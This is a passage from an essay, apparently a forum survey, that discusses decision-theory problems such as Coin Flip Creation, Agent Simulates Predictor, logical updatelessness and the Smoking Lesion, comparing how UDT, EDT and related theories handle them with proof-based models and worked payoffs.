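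Oesterheld suspects that no statement of the form "this physical process implements this algorithm" is objectively true or false, because he sees no way to test one. He considers saying that a process implements a program to the extent that their outputs correlate, but finds this inadequate for identifying which process is the agent. Merge sort and insertion sort, for example, return the same list for any input but sort it differently.

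Some philosophical accounts make implementation more definite. According to *Computational Implementation* (2016), a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, which requires the system to move reliably between states as the model's instructions prescribe. The paper uses this account to answer arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that implementation is trivial. Shagrir argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that a system computes partly because its states have meaning, so laptops and nervous systems compute but hurricanes don't.

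The reliability requirement removes the worry that any rock might be running A, but it doesn't settle which model an egoist should identify with. A detailed model describes A but not A′, while a coarser one that leaves out the edited step may accurately describe both. Even if it were a fact that Omega's tails agent fits the coarse model but not the detailed one, the agent would still not know whether the $1,000 was its own.

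Oesterheld proposes that the agent, instead of looking for itself in each possible world, add to every one an imaginary, non-physical copy of itself, a "logical zombie", and reason as if it were that copy. The agent then chooses by how the copy's act correlates with events in the world. In One Button Per World, this agent never presses the button, even if world 2 obviously contains nothing that runs its theory. Oesterheld says it is unclear what the agent would do in Coin Flip Creation. One likely reason is that the description specifies how the coin correlates with the agent Omega built, but not how it correlates with a copy Omega didn't build. Whether the copy's one-boxing is evidence of heads depends on which of Omega's possible creations it resembles, so the proposal still leaves a question of identity.

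A commenter on *Naturalized induction* saw no advantage in this over UDT, which they understood as a form of EDT in which the agent conditions on "this source code implements this policy". Under selection, that is evidence about where Omega can install A, but not about how the coin fell. One-boxing therefore has the same value as in the table, but the agent has to know which source code is its own.

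### Tracing the agent back to its maker

*Identity and quining in UDT* proposes to define the agent by its origin. The motivating case is a variant of the unfair problem in which Omega always simulates a UDT agent instead of a TDT agent. A UDT player does worse than others there because it identifies with the simulation. According to the post, source code alone doesn't give an agent enough information to locate itself. The agent should instead consider what its "precursor", the programmer or earlier program that built it, would have had reason to build. A precursor has reason to want its creation to coordinate with a copy that Omega made of it, but not with one that arose by coincidence. A commenter objected that such agents would fail to cooperate with their copies. The reply was that two agents with symmetric precursors would cooperate, because what one precursor builds determines what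 the other builds.

In Coin Flip Creation, the precursor is Omega. If the agent supposes that its precursor produced a one-boxer, it can infer that the coin came up heads and the box is full. That inference is valid for selection, overriding and editing, so the agent one-boxes without having to decide whether A′ is A. But the proposal was attractive because a rational precursor builds whatever serves its goals, and that reason for trusting the inference doesn't apply here. Omega builds whichever agent the coin flip determines, and by then no design could improve the agent's prospects.

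*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* reaches a similar inference, starting from a problem FDT hasn't solved, which is how to suppose that a fixed program has a different output. One of its alternatives is "policy-dependent source code", in which an agent considering another act supposes that it had different code all along. In the discussion under the post, the proponent of this approach accepts that something must then have been different about how the programmers wrote the code, and eventually about the laws of physics, the initial conditions or some random event. For Omega's agent, the random event is the coin flip. The proponent expects the approach to have much in common with EDT, and here it recommends one-boxing for the same reason as EDT.

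A commenter on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* worried that such suppositions could lead an agent to act on the rewards of a world it isn't in. Say an agent has learned over many rounds that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. A world in which its code made it go right despite that experience might be so different from ours that going right would probably give 100 there, and the agent might then go right. The proponent answered that it is even stranger to suppose that a program built to maximise its reward goes right when left is obviously better.

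The worry is weaker in Coin Flip Creation, where the problem description specifies how the agent would have been made differently and what would have been in the box. An agent with an ordinary history has no such description.

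## Agent Simulates Predictor: when longer thinking loses influence over the prediction

When Omega selects its agent from a pool, only the number of boxes a program would take matters, not how the program reaches its answer or how long it needs. Nesov thought that more than the final choice matters in some problems. His example was Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), in which the agent loses the million because it thinks too thoroughly before choosing.

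### Drescher's problem

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who also writes on philosophy, proposed ASP in April 2010. He distilled it from prisoner's dilemmas that raise a similar difficulty, and he credits Wei Dai and others with discussing those dilemmas. Vladimir Slepnev (2011), who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, introduced the problem there in *Example decision theory problem*.

ASP is Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor and a powerful agent. The predictor doesn't have enough computing power to run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about the program in general terms. The agent has enough power to run the whole of the predictor's program. A UDT agent in this position leaves with $1,000:

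1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. In Drescher's words, it then "does not regard the prediction outcome as contingent on the agent's computation".
3. Taking the second box now looks like a free $1,000, whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't follow the agent's simulation in detail, but it can work out that the agent will go through these steps. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

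An agent too weak to run the predictor would have one-boxed and collected the million. Slepnev found it troubling that a human like himself can win here while UDT can't.

The predictor's output depends on how the agent reasons, but the agent stops taking this into account once it has calculated the output. It then assumes the predictor would behave the same whatever the agent did. A commenter under Slepnev's post thought the problem itself made this assumption, and therefore contradicted itself, since it also assumes that the predictor foresees the agent's two-boxing.

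UDT was supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. Simulating the predictor has the same effect as making the opaque box transparent, and a UDT agent that sees a full box still leaves the $1,000, for the same reason that it pays in Counterfactual Mugging. But the agent learns the predictor's output by calculation, not observation. UDT 1.1 chooses a policy without updating on what the agent has observed, but it does use everything the agent has calculated. Agents that search for proofs face a further obstacle. The predictor can foresee one-boxing only if the agent stops after using a small part of its computing power, and the agent doesn't know during its search that it will stop so soon. It therefore never finds a proof that one-boxing leads to a full box.

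### A formal model

By 2015 Slepnev had found a way to model the problem by giving one party more computing power and the other stronger axioms. The model uses two standard formal systems, Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA is a set of axioms about the natural numbers that can describe any computer program and check any finite run of one. ZFC is the usual foundation for mathematics. It proves that PA is sound, while PA can't prove even that ZFC is consistent.

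The agent A again outputs 1 for one box and 2 for both. It searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then does the same for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, in that order. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes.

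The argument relies on a fact that ZFC can prove quickly about any program that it can quickly show to stop within N steps:

> A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1

If PA proves that A outputs 1, then A outputs 1, because PA is sound. Conversely, if A outputs 1, PA can prove it by going through the run one step at a time.

Suppose first that the agent has the stronger axioms. It searches proofs in ZFC up to length N, while the predictor searches proofs of any length in PA. The agent can't run the predictor's search, but it can prove that the search makes no mistakes. It derives from the equivalence above that if it one-boxes, PA proves that it does, so the box is full and it gets $1,000,000.

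The agent looks for a proof that an action yields $1,001,000 before it looks for a proof of $1,000,000, but it won't find the first. If it proved that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, it would take both boxes. PA then couldn't prove that the agent one-boxes, so the box would be empty and the agent would get $1,000, which means ZFC would have proved something false. ZFC would also have proved something false if the agent found a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 or that two-boxing yields exactly $1,000,000. The agent therefore one-boxes. Its search is finite, so PA can check it, and the predictor fills the box.

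Now give the agent PA and the predictor ZFC. The predictor searches proofs up to length N. The agent searches all the proofs in PA, using an oracle to tell whether a given search would ever succeed. It has the power to run the predictor's entire search, and PA can prove what the result is:

- If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof and takes both boxes.
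- If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. It has no proof that either act yields more, so the agent again takes both boxes.

This reasoning is short enough for the predictor to carry out in ZFC. The predictor proves that the agent two-boxes, so it leaves the box empty.

| | Agent trusts the predictor | Agent simulates the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's search | ZFC, up to length N | All of PA |
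| Predictor's search | All of PA | ZFC, up to length N |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The same results hold if both parties have oracles, as long as the one with the weaker axioms has the stronger oracle. The predictor is right in both columns, so the agent's poor result in the second isn't due to a wrong prediction.

### Can the agent trust the predictor's axioms?

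The agent that does worse has more computing power but weaker axioms. It can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so it can't prove that the predictor will avoid false conclusions. One could argue that such an agent is right to take both boxes, because it has no proof that the prediction will match its choice.

But the agent's reasoning still looks wrong. PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000. Since the agent two-boxes, any statement about what follows if it one-boxes is trivially true. It would be less worrying if PA proved both statements, or neither, because then the agent wouldn't have a definite low estimate for the act that would have served it better.

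A commenter on Slepnev's post called the predictor's "epistemic advantage" unfair and noted that the agent and the predictor can't both have it. Suppose the agent's system and the predictor's system each proved the other consistent. If the agent's system were inconsistent, the predictor's system could prove that by checking the contradiction. Since it also proves that the agent's system is consistent, it would be inconsistent too. The agent's system could prove this implication, and because it also proves the predictor's system consistent, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that.

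So if the agent gets the axiom it lacks, the predictor must lack the corresponding one. According to the commenter, the predictor then can't prove what the agent will do. In the model, a predictor without a proof leaves the box empty. The missing axiom explains why this agent can't reason its way to one-boxing, but supplying it wouldn't get the agent the million. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't need certainty to one-box. The agent's main trouble is that it treats the prediction as settled after calculating it.

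### Nesov's reading

On Nesov's account, an agent that thinks for too long has no instance in the predictor's reasoning, so it has to decide how to think as well as what to do. In 2012 he suggested that the agent could choose to decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources and without simulating the predictor, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do.

In a simplified case, the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps. If the program hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes that the agent will two-box.

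| | Agent decides within N steps | Agent takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), one-boxing is the right act only if the agent decides quickly. Treutlein noted that the whole program matters in ASP, whereas choosing the right act is enough in his own problem, Coin Flip Creation. A program that one-boxes after simulating everything it can gets nothing in ASP, though Omega would select it after heads in Coin Flip Creation.

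Another difference is that in Coin Flip Creation the agent can lose its instance in front of the boxes, while in ASP it always stands there and can lose only its instance inside the predictor. ASP has no counterpart in another world who gets the million instead, so an altruistic agent has the same reason to decide early as an egoistic one. ASP therefore supports Nesov's claim that an agent's thinking can change what it controls, without the doubtful assumptions about identity that Coin Flip Creation needs. For the same reason, it doesn't support the claim that a choice can determine which world the chooser is in.

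Losing influence over the prediction can help the agent. If the predictor assumed one-boxing whenever it ran out of time, a slow agent would find the opaque box full and could take both boxes for $1,001,000. The agent would then have good reason to think slowly on purpose. Whether thinking less helps therefore depends on what the predictor does when it can't follow the agent's reasoning, so the agent needs to know this.

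### Is the problem fair?

In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong (2018) accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that Newcomb's problem is fair but doubts that it covers ASP, where the predictor can predict only algorithms below a certain complexity.

One reply listed three essentially equivalent classes of problems that are fair for UDT: tree-shaped single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. ASP doesn't translate into any of them, and the commenter had found no class of fair problems made up of programs without oracles. Another reply described a hypothetical long series of ASP problems in which the predictor can see what the agent did in all the earlier ones. A predictor that learns from experience would eventually predict any consistent policy correctly, whatever the agent's source code. The payoff would then depend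 only on the policy, as fairness requires.

This is a good defence of ASP as a repeated problem, but Drescher's agent plays only once. It can appeal to the series only if the predictor can observe similar cases some other way, such as by simulating smaller versions of the agent.

Leong suspected that any theory that does well on ASP must do badly on other problems. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if one theory handles problems like ASP and another handles the rest, one could build a third that works out which kind of problem it faces and then uses the appropriate theory. But in ASP, recognising the problem takes computing time, and a theory that takes too long to do it can no longer influence the prediction. The commenter's other point, which seems sounder, is that calling a problem unfair is a poor excuse for not trying to solve it, and that what matters is how a theory does on the problems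 agents will actually face.

### Choosing how long to run

Most versions of UDT let an agent reason about how the payoff depends on its output. The agent can also reason about how the payoff depends on its running time, and then choose both output and running time. If it proves that one-boxing within N steps yields $1,000,000, it can one-box within N steps. This treats deciding how to think as an ordinary decision about another property of the program.

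The method works easily for an agent with a halting oracle. The oracle answers instantly, so the agent's running time stays short enough for the predictor. An agent without an oracle has to search through proofs, and a large N alone doesn't ensure that it has enough time. The predictor's program has to specify N, which takes about 20 bits if N is a random number just under a million. Any proof about the predictor has to quote that program, so the proof is longer than 20 bits. But there are already 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so an agent that tries strings one after another exceeds N before it reaches the proof it needs. Making N larger doesn't help if it stays random, because its description grows too.

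The agent can succeed if N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents. One such agent has a running time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the proof it needs, and it one-boxes successfully whenever N is larger than that running time. This solution is limited to problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent outputs and how soon, and deciding earlier never hurts. An agent facing the predictor that assumes one-boxing by default would benefit from thinking slowly, so that case falls outside the class.

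### Nesov's diagonal method

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, tried to solve ASP by preventing the agent from learning the prediction too early. He borrowed a trick from the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. If such a program existed, another could simulate it and do the opposite of what it concluded.

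An agent can use the trick on itself by searching for a proof of what it will do and, if it finds one, doing something else. If its formal system is sound, the search can't find such a proof, because the agent would make it false. This protects the agent from the absurd proofs that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10. Suppose the agent can prove within length L that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it could also prove within length L that one-boxing yields $0, the two proofs would combine into a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that it doesn't one-box. An agent that applies the trick to all proofs up to that length therefore can't find the $0 proof before it decides.

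In ASP, Nesov applied the trick to the prediction. The predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it fails. The agent spends its first M steps looking for a proof that the predictor predicts one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. A sound predictor predicts one-boxing only if the agent one-boxes, so the agent can't find such a proof within M steps. It may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor predicts one-boxing, which is all it needs to prove in order to choose.

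Slepnev objected in the comments that an agent with such a rule seems to invite a prediction of two-boxing. Nesov answered that the rule makes the prediction impossible to derive outright but leaves it derivable given the agent's own choice. Wei Dai countered that if the predictor does predict one-boxing, a record of the predictor's run is a proof of this, and an agent that goes through all proofs up to a given length should find it. Nesov replied that the agent stops before it gets that far, because M is very small compared with what the agent could do and the agent acts as soon as it has proved the conditional statement.

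The reply answers Dai's objection, but it relies mainly on the agent deciding early. The diagonal step protects the agent only during the short time it spends thinking. Nesov listed proving that both parties would one-box as an open problem.

Dai also asked how the agent could tell which parts of the world are opponents whose decisions it should avoid predicting. Nesov tentatively answered that it might avoid predicting all sorts of facts. He thought the agent plausibly controls an event if it can't predict the event outright but can predict it given its own choice. This would fit his account of Coin Flip Creation, where the agent doesn't know how the coin fell but can infer the result from its own choice. But an EDT agent in the Smoking Lesion that doesn't know whether it has the lesion could also infer this from its choice, so the proposal needs some restriction on how the agent makes the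 inference to distinguish control from mere evidence.

### Deciding in view of the predictor

Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm that makes its choice at a stage the predictor can still simulate. He presented it as a minimal solution that behaves correctly for good reasons, not as a finished theory. It had trouble with two harder versions of ASP that a reader suggested.

In one version of the problem, the agent has to output a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes, so it must do the long calculation. Mennen thought a modified algorithm could divide its output into parts and choose the boxes before it produced the simulation. It would have to decide early which divisions to consider and how much effort to spend on each. It might also have to prove that it will later simulate the predictor correctly, which raises difficult questions about whether a formal system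 can rely on its own proofs. He suggested giving the simulation to a separate subroutine that would be easier to reason about.

In the other version, the agent needs the completed simulation as a key to access the problem, so it already knows what the predictor did by the time it can choose. The reader asked what principle would lead the agent to set aside something it had already worked out, and Mennen had no good answer. This seriously limits every remedy that depends on stopping early, because the agent can't skip the calculation here. It has to know the prediction and still not act on it, much as it does when it pays in Counterfactual Mugging.

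### Choosing a policy from an early state

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) has the agent choose a policy before it knows much, then use everything it learns later to carry that policy out. His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market in which traders bet on which statements are true.

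Suppose the agent has time to run the inductor for n stages. It pauses at a much earlier stage, f(n), and uses the probabilities from that stage to select a policy. The policy is a program that takes the beliefs of stage n as input and outputs an act. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and performs the act the policy outputs.

In ASP the predictor can run the inductor for g(n) stages, which is fewer than n. By stage n the agent can see exactly what the predictor will do. But if the agent selects its policy at a stage f(n) that is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can follow the whole selection and respond to the policy selected. At stage f(n) the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, and it expects a one-boxing policy to earn more. Selecting a policy early also works when the agent can't avoid simulating the predictor, as long as it understands the problem by stage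 f(n), because the policy can require one-boxing whatever the agent later learns.

The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can one-box with a probability just above that and sometimes take the extra $1,000. If it puts in an amount proportional to the probability p that it assigns to one-boxing, the agent does best by always one-boxing:

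> 95% cutoff: $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $1,000,050
>
> Proportional: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest at p = 1

The difficulty is choosing f. Demski gives log(n) as an example. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that could run the inductor for a million stages would choose its policy after about 20. If the predictor can run only 15 stages, that is too late to influence the prediction. But a logical inductor's beliefs at a very early stage are close to arbitrary, so a policy based on them may be foolish. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" that offers no guidance on how early to choose.

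The same trade-off appears in a version of Counterfactual Mugging in which the coin is a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. The agent pays Omega if the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). Making it pay for easier digits too requires an earlier stage, at which the agent takes wilder possibilities seriously. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings and ASP problems at the beginning and deciding as soon as one turned up. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to detect them.

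No choice of f helps with another problem, Troll Bridge. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses as a random experiment. If there were a proof that crossing yields 0, the agent would cross only as an experiment, and crossing would yield 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P, so the agent can conclude that crossing yields 0. It then stays put, although crossing deliberately would have been safe. Choosing an earlier stage only delays the proof. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

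### Learning to decide early

An agent might also learn when to stop thinking. If it plays ASP many times against a predictor that bases each prediction on earlier rounds, it can discover that one-boxing now leads to full boxes later. But then its only reason to one-box is the effect on later rounds, so it will two-box in the first round if it cares little about later ones, and in the last round if it knows that round is the last.

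One proposal from LessWrong avoids this by having the agent practise first. It spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems drawn at random, trying to get the highest payoff in each one separately. It may notice that agents who decide early do better in certain kinds of problems, and then decide early in the real one. The predictor can follow this part of the agent's reasoning even if it can't follow the rest. Another contributor objected that a much more powerful agent could always work out the prediction and act against it, so the predictor can't be reliable on the first round. The reply was that the agent could do this but has no reason to, since it gains more by being predictable. However, the agent might not learn to decide early in time, and then taking both boxes may be its best option.

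### The rock that demands $9

In all the remedies, the agent settles its choice before it has thought everything through. In bargaining, whoever does this first can gain an advantage. A commenter on Leong's post believes that Drescher distilled ASP from a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe. In the game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

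A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't understand UDT very well but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, and so writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does foresee this and writes 1, because that gets it $1 and any higher number gets it nothing. Two UDT agents might have agreed on $5 each, but here the weaker player gets $9.

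Slepnev put this on a list of open problems as "the stupid winner paradox". One early reply was that there is no paradox, because the description turns the weak player into a rock with "$9" written on it, and nobody can get more than $1 out of such a rock. Thirteen years later, someone posted an answer arguing that the human is not like a rock, since the human demands $9 because of how the agent reasons and might have asked for less from an agent that would have refused. The same applies to the predictor in ASP, which leaves the box empty because it has understood that the agent will simulate it.

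This makes it important for the agent to distinguish rocks from players who are reasoning about it. Suppose that a fraction r of the opponents who might demand $9 are real rocks, and that the others would ask for $5 if they expected the agent to insist on $5. An agent that always gives way gets $1. An agent that always insists on $5 gets:

> r × $0 + (1 − r) × $5

Insisting is better if r is below 0.8. An agent that can tell rocks from reasoning players does better still, since it can take $1 from the rocks and $5 from everyone else. But then a reasoning player gains by becoming as much like a rock as possible, committing to $9 without considering how the agent would respond. If both players commit this way, both get nothing.

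ASP has no such conflict, because the predictor has no interest in the money and an agent that decides early harms nobody. But when two agents bargain, deciding early can't be equally good advice for both. Leong accepted that extra predictive power sometimes hurts an agent: "that's just life when interacting with other agents". That may be true when the other party is a literal rock, but it is a less satisfactory answer when the other party is the human, who gets $9 only because the agent is known to give way.

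### How much should an agent forget?

According to the 2023-style answer to Slepnev's list, an agent should be "logically updateless", choosing its policy as if it hadn't yet worked out the relevant mathematics, but nobody knew how to do this without causing other problems.

Demski's method is a compromise of this kind. Christiano thought it was very close to UDT2, an earlier sketch of a logically updateless theory. Demski replied that UDT2 had no precise definition and was meant to be completely updateless, while his own agent is only mostly updateless, with f determining the degree.

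In an exchange under Demski's post from about 2024, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use stage f(n). Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may hand control to entities we don't think of as existing, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. Martín Soto replied that additional stages give some protection against learning too much, but leave more to the silly decisions of the earliest stage. He argued that the problem has no fully general solution, because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has already thought about all of it or started with the right assumptions by luck.

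Another contributor to the forum describes forgetting, or setting aside part of what one knows, as in effect letting a more ignorant agent decide. The original agent can choose which agent to follow based on its general character, without first checking what that agent would decide. Versions of the original agent in worlds with different facts could then coordinate by all following the same ignorant agent. In ASP, the ignorant agent would be one simple enough for the predictor to understand. The powerful agent would still have to choose it before working out what the predictor had done, or have some reason not to use what it had learned.

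## Whether the argument also applies to genes and accidents

A predictor has to reason about the agent, as does Omega when it selects one program over another, but genes and cosmic rays don't reason at all. Treutlein asked in the same exchange whether Nesov's argument also applies to them. If one-boxing keeps an agent out of the tails world, then not smoking should keep UDT agents out of worlds where they carry the gene for cancer. UDT would then refrain from smoking in the Smoking Lesion, as people usually say EDT does, and the most common objection to EDT would apply equally to UDT.

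Treutlein supported the parallel with a dilemma. Suppose a study shows that UDT agents who carry the gene smoke more than UDT agents who don't. Something must then be keeping abstaining UDT agents out of the group of carriers, much as Omega keeps one-boxers out of the tails world. He agreed that a UDT agent would probably smoke if the people in the study reasoned differently from it or hadn't heard of the study's results. But he thought an EDT agent would smoke too, because it would know that it was unlike those people. In both cases, UDT and EDT agents would make the same choice.

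### What the gene would have to do

A deterministic program gives the same output for the same inputs, whether or not the person running it carries the gene. Among people who would otherwise all run the same program, the gene can therefore be correlated with smoking only if it changes the program's inputs, replaces the program with another, or changes the person's action after the program has finished. Treutlein's first supposition doesn't specify which of these happens. Nesov's argument works only if the gene replaces the program, because otherwise everyone still runs the agent's program.

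Imagine a gene that is as strict as Omega. Half of all people have it, and they only ever develop brains whose reasoning ends in smoking, while everyone else only ever develops brains whose reasoning ends in abstaining. Let s be the chance that a person gets the agent's program if its output fits. With the payoffs of the Smoking Lesion, an egoistic agent calculates:

> Refrain: s × 0.5 × 0.99 × $1,000,000 = s × $495,000
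>
> Smoke: s × 0.5 × (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000) = s × $5,500

For a gene like this, Treutlein's parallel holds, and an egoistic UDT agent that accepts Nesov's argument should not smoke.

An ordinary gene might make carriers more likely to grow up as UDT agents, but not because of anything UDT recommends about tobacco. Suppose half the population carries the gene, and 30% of carriers and 10% of other people become UDT agents. Three quarters of UDT agents then carry the gene, and that share would be the same whether UDT recommended smoking or abstaining. An agent that learns it runs UDT has evidence that it carries the harmful gene, but its choice adds no further evidence, so if it enjoys smoking, it may as well smoke.

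This is the difference between the coin and the gene that Treutlein could not find. Omega enforces the match for any algorithm, so where an algorithm can run depends on its output. With an ordinary gene, the algorithm's output does not affect who carries the gene. Natural selection complicates this because it favours some genes for the behaviour they produce, but it works over generations and not on the person deciding whether to smoke.

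### Whose behaviour the study records

A correlation in a whole population can also come entirely from people who decide differently from the agent. In a population of 10,000, for example, half the people using each decision method might be carriers. Most people follow their impulses. The EDT agents apply the population's figures to themselves and don't smoke, while the UDT agents smoke.

| | Carriers who smoke | Others who smoke | Smokers who are carriers | Abstainers who are carriers |
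|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 impulsive people | 3,600 of 4,000 | 400 of 4,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 EDT agents | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | no smokers | 50% |
| 1,000 UDT agents | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 50% | no abstainers |
| Everyone | 4,100 of 5,000 | 900 of 5,000 | 82% | 18% |

In a study of everyone, smoking is strong evidence of the gene. But a UDT agent that knows which row it is in has an even chance of being a carrier. If all the UDT agents gave up smoking, 500 of them would still be carriers. The share of carriers among smokers in the study would change to 90%, although nobody's genes would have changed.

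The EDT agents in the second row are making a mistake by EDT's own standards. No agent like them smoked in the study, so its 82% figure comes from other people. One contributor to LessWrong points out that if the whole world consisted of such agents, none of them would smoke, and there would be no correlation to worry about. If they then compared themselves only with each other, and some of them smoked now and then, they would find that smoking was not evidence about the gene, and they would all smoke. The contributor concludes that the usual argument against EDT puts the agent in the wrong reference class (the group whose frequencies it applies to itself), but could not define the right one more exactly than as sufficiently similar agents in sufficiently similar circumstances.

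That supports the second half of Treutlein's dilemma. If the correlation comes from people who decide differently, neither UDT nor a careful EDT agent has any reason to refrain.

### The tickle defence and Newcomb's Soda

The tickle defence applies when a gene alters the program's inputs, for example by producing a craving. Suppose that 90% of carriers crave cigarettes and only 10% of other people do. People with the craving smoke 80% of the time and people without it 20% of the time, whether or not they carry the gene. If half of all people are carriers, the chance that someone carries the gene is:

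> Given only that they smoke: 74%
>
> Given that they have the craving: 90%
>
> Given that they have the craving and smoke: 90%
>
> Given that they have the craving and abstain: 90%

Once the agent notices the craving, EDT compares both acts at the same 90% risk, and smoking comes out $1,000 ahead.

The defence still allows one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. According to *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, one-boxing is usually still good news to an agent who knows its own motives, because a duplicate does the same thing for the same reasons and an accurate predictor foresees the result. So an EDT agent can smoke and still one-box. Philosophers have also discussed a stronger version, the meta-tickle defence, which makes EDT take both boxes.

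In Newcomb's Soda there is no craving to notice. Each subject in a trial drinks one of two sodas. One inclines people towards chocolate ice cream and the other towards vanilla, without their noticing. Everyone who drank the first soda gets $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. Suppose that 90% of earlier subjects who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda. EDT then compares:

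> Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
>
> Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

*Chocolate ice cream after all* recommends chocolate, provided the earlier subjects knew, as the agent does, that the soda and the ice cream were linked. How well a study can predict a reader's outcome depends on how accurately it describes its subjects and how well they represent its readers.

The soda is closer to Omega's coin than a gene is, because the experimenters can assign it at random. But random assignment also means that half of all UDT agents drink each soda whatever UDT recommends. They average $500,000 if they all eat chocolate and $501,000 if they all eat vanilla. The 90% figure could hold among informed UDT agents only if the soda interfered with their reasoning or their movements. Interference with their movements would override their choice, so a UDT agent would gain nothing by choosing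 chocolate. If the soda instead changed their reasoning, it would be editing the agent, and the answer would again depend on whether the edited agent is still the same one.

*Chocolate ice cream after all* argues that a person can in some sense choose their genes. In its A,B-Game, a perfect predictor announces that everyone who presses button A has a gene for living to 100, while everyone who presses B has a gene that kills people at 40 on average. The post recommends pressing A. But it also considers a population in which 90% of people with the good gene press A without thinking, and 10% of people with the bad gene press A because of evidential reasoning. In that population, anyone who reasons their way to A must have the bad gene, so the reasoning gives them no reason to press it. A person therefore needs to know how people like them came to perform an act, as well as who performed it.

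### The Two-Boxing Gene and Wei Dai's reply

Oesterheld presented the forerunner of Coin Flip Creation in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. In it, a study shows that most people who two-box in such problems have a certain gene and that one-boxers don't. Omega looks at the agent's DNA, without simulating the agent, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the gene is absent. Oesterheld presumed that most readers would one-box, and asked how the problem differed from a standard medical case in which a gene causes both gum-chewing and throat abscesses.

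Dai replied that UDT agents in effect choose between two kinds of mathematical multiverse, only one of which is logically consistent. Their choice determines whether their own genes are correlated with two-boxing. If UDT agents one-box, only genes that produce compulsions or other ways of deciding are correlated with two-boxing. If they two-box, the genes that lead people to use UDT are too.

Whether that helps them depends on how Omega picked the gene. Suppose Omega picked it at random from all human genes, and in this world it happens to be correlated with two-boxing. Then the same boxes are full whatever UDT agents do, so they should two-box and take the extra $1,000. Now suppose Omega looks for the most common gene correlated with two-boxing, and that this would be the gene for UDT if UDT agents two-boxed. Then they should one-box, because they each get $1,000,000 if they do and $1,000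 if they don't.

Oesterheld doubted that the random version was still a Newcomb-like problem, because Omega would mostly be looking at irrelevant genes, whereas the gene for abscesses always has its effect. Dai explained that he had wanted to match the medical case, in which one gene happens to cause both gum-chewing and abscesses, and nobody looks for the genes of gum-chewers in order to give them abscesses.

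Dai's argument differs from Nesov's. In Dai's, UDT agents change what a search for two-boxing genes finds, and therefore which gene Omega checks. They don't change which genes they carry or which worlds they are in. Their influence on the search is ordinary logical dependence, and it gives them no reason to avoid smoking, because cancer doesn't depend on which genes a study links to smoking.

A commenter on Oesterheld's post suggested that the study acts like the simulation in Newcomb's problem, provided that its subjects reason in the same way as the agent and know as much. If the subjects just did whatever felt right, the commenter would two-box and smoke. Oesterheld had considered treating the study as a simulation but dropped the idea, because ordinary medical studies would then be simulations too, and TDT might turn into EDT. The commenter agreed that the two theories would be very similar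 whenever the evidence concerned the unknown output of the agent's own decision. But a study of people who reason exactly like the agent reveals only what the agent will choose. For the agent's health to depend on that choice, something would have to respond to it, as Omega does when it fills the box.

### The red and green boxes

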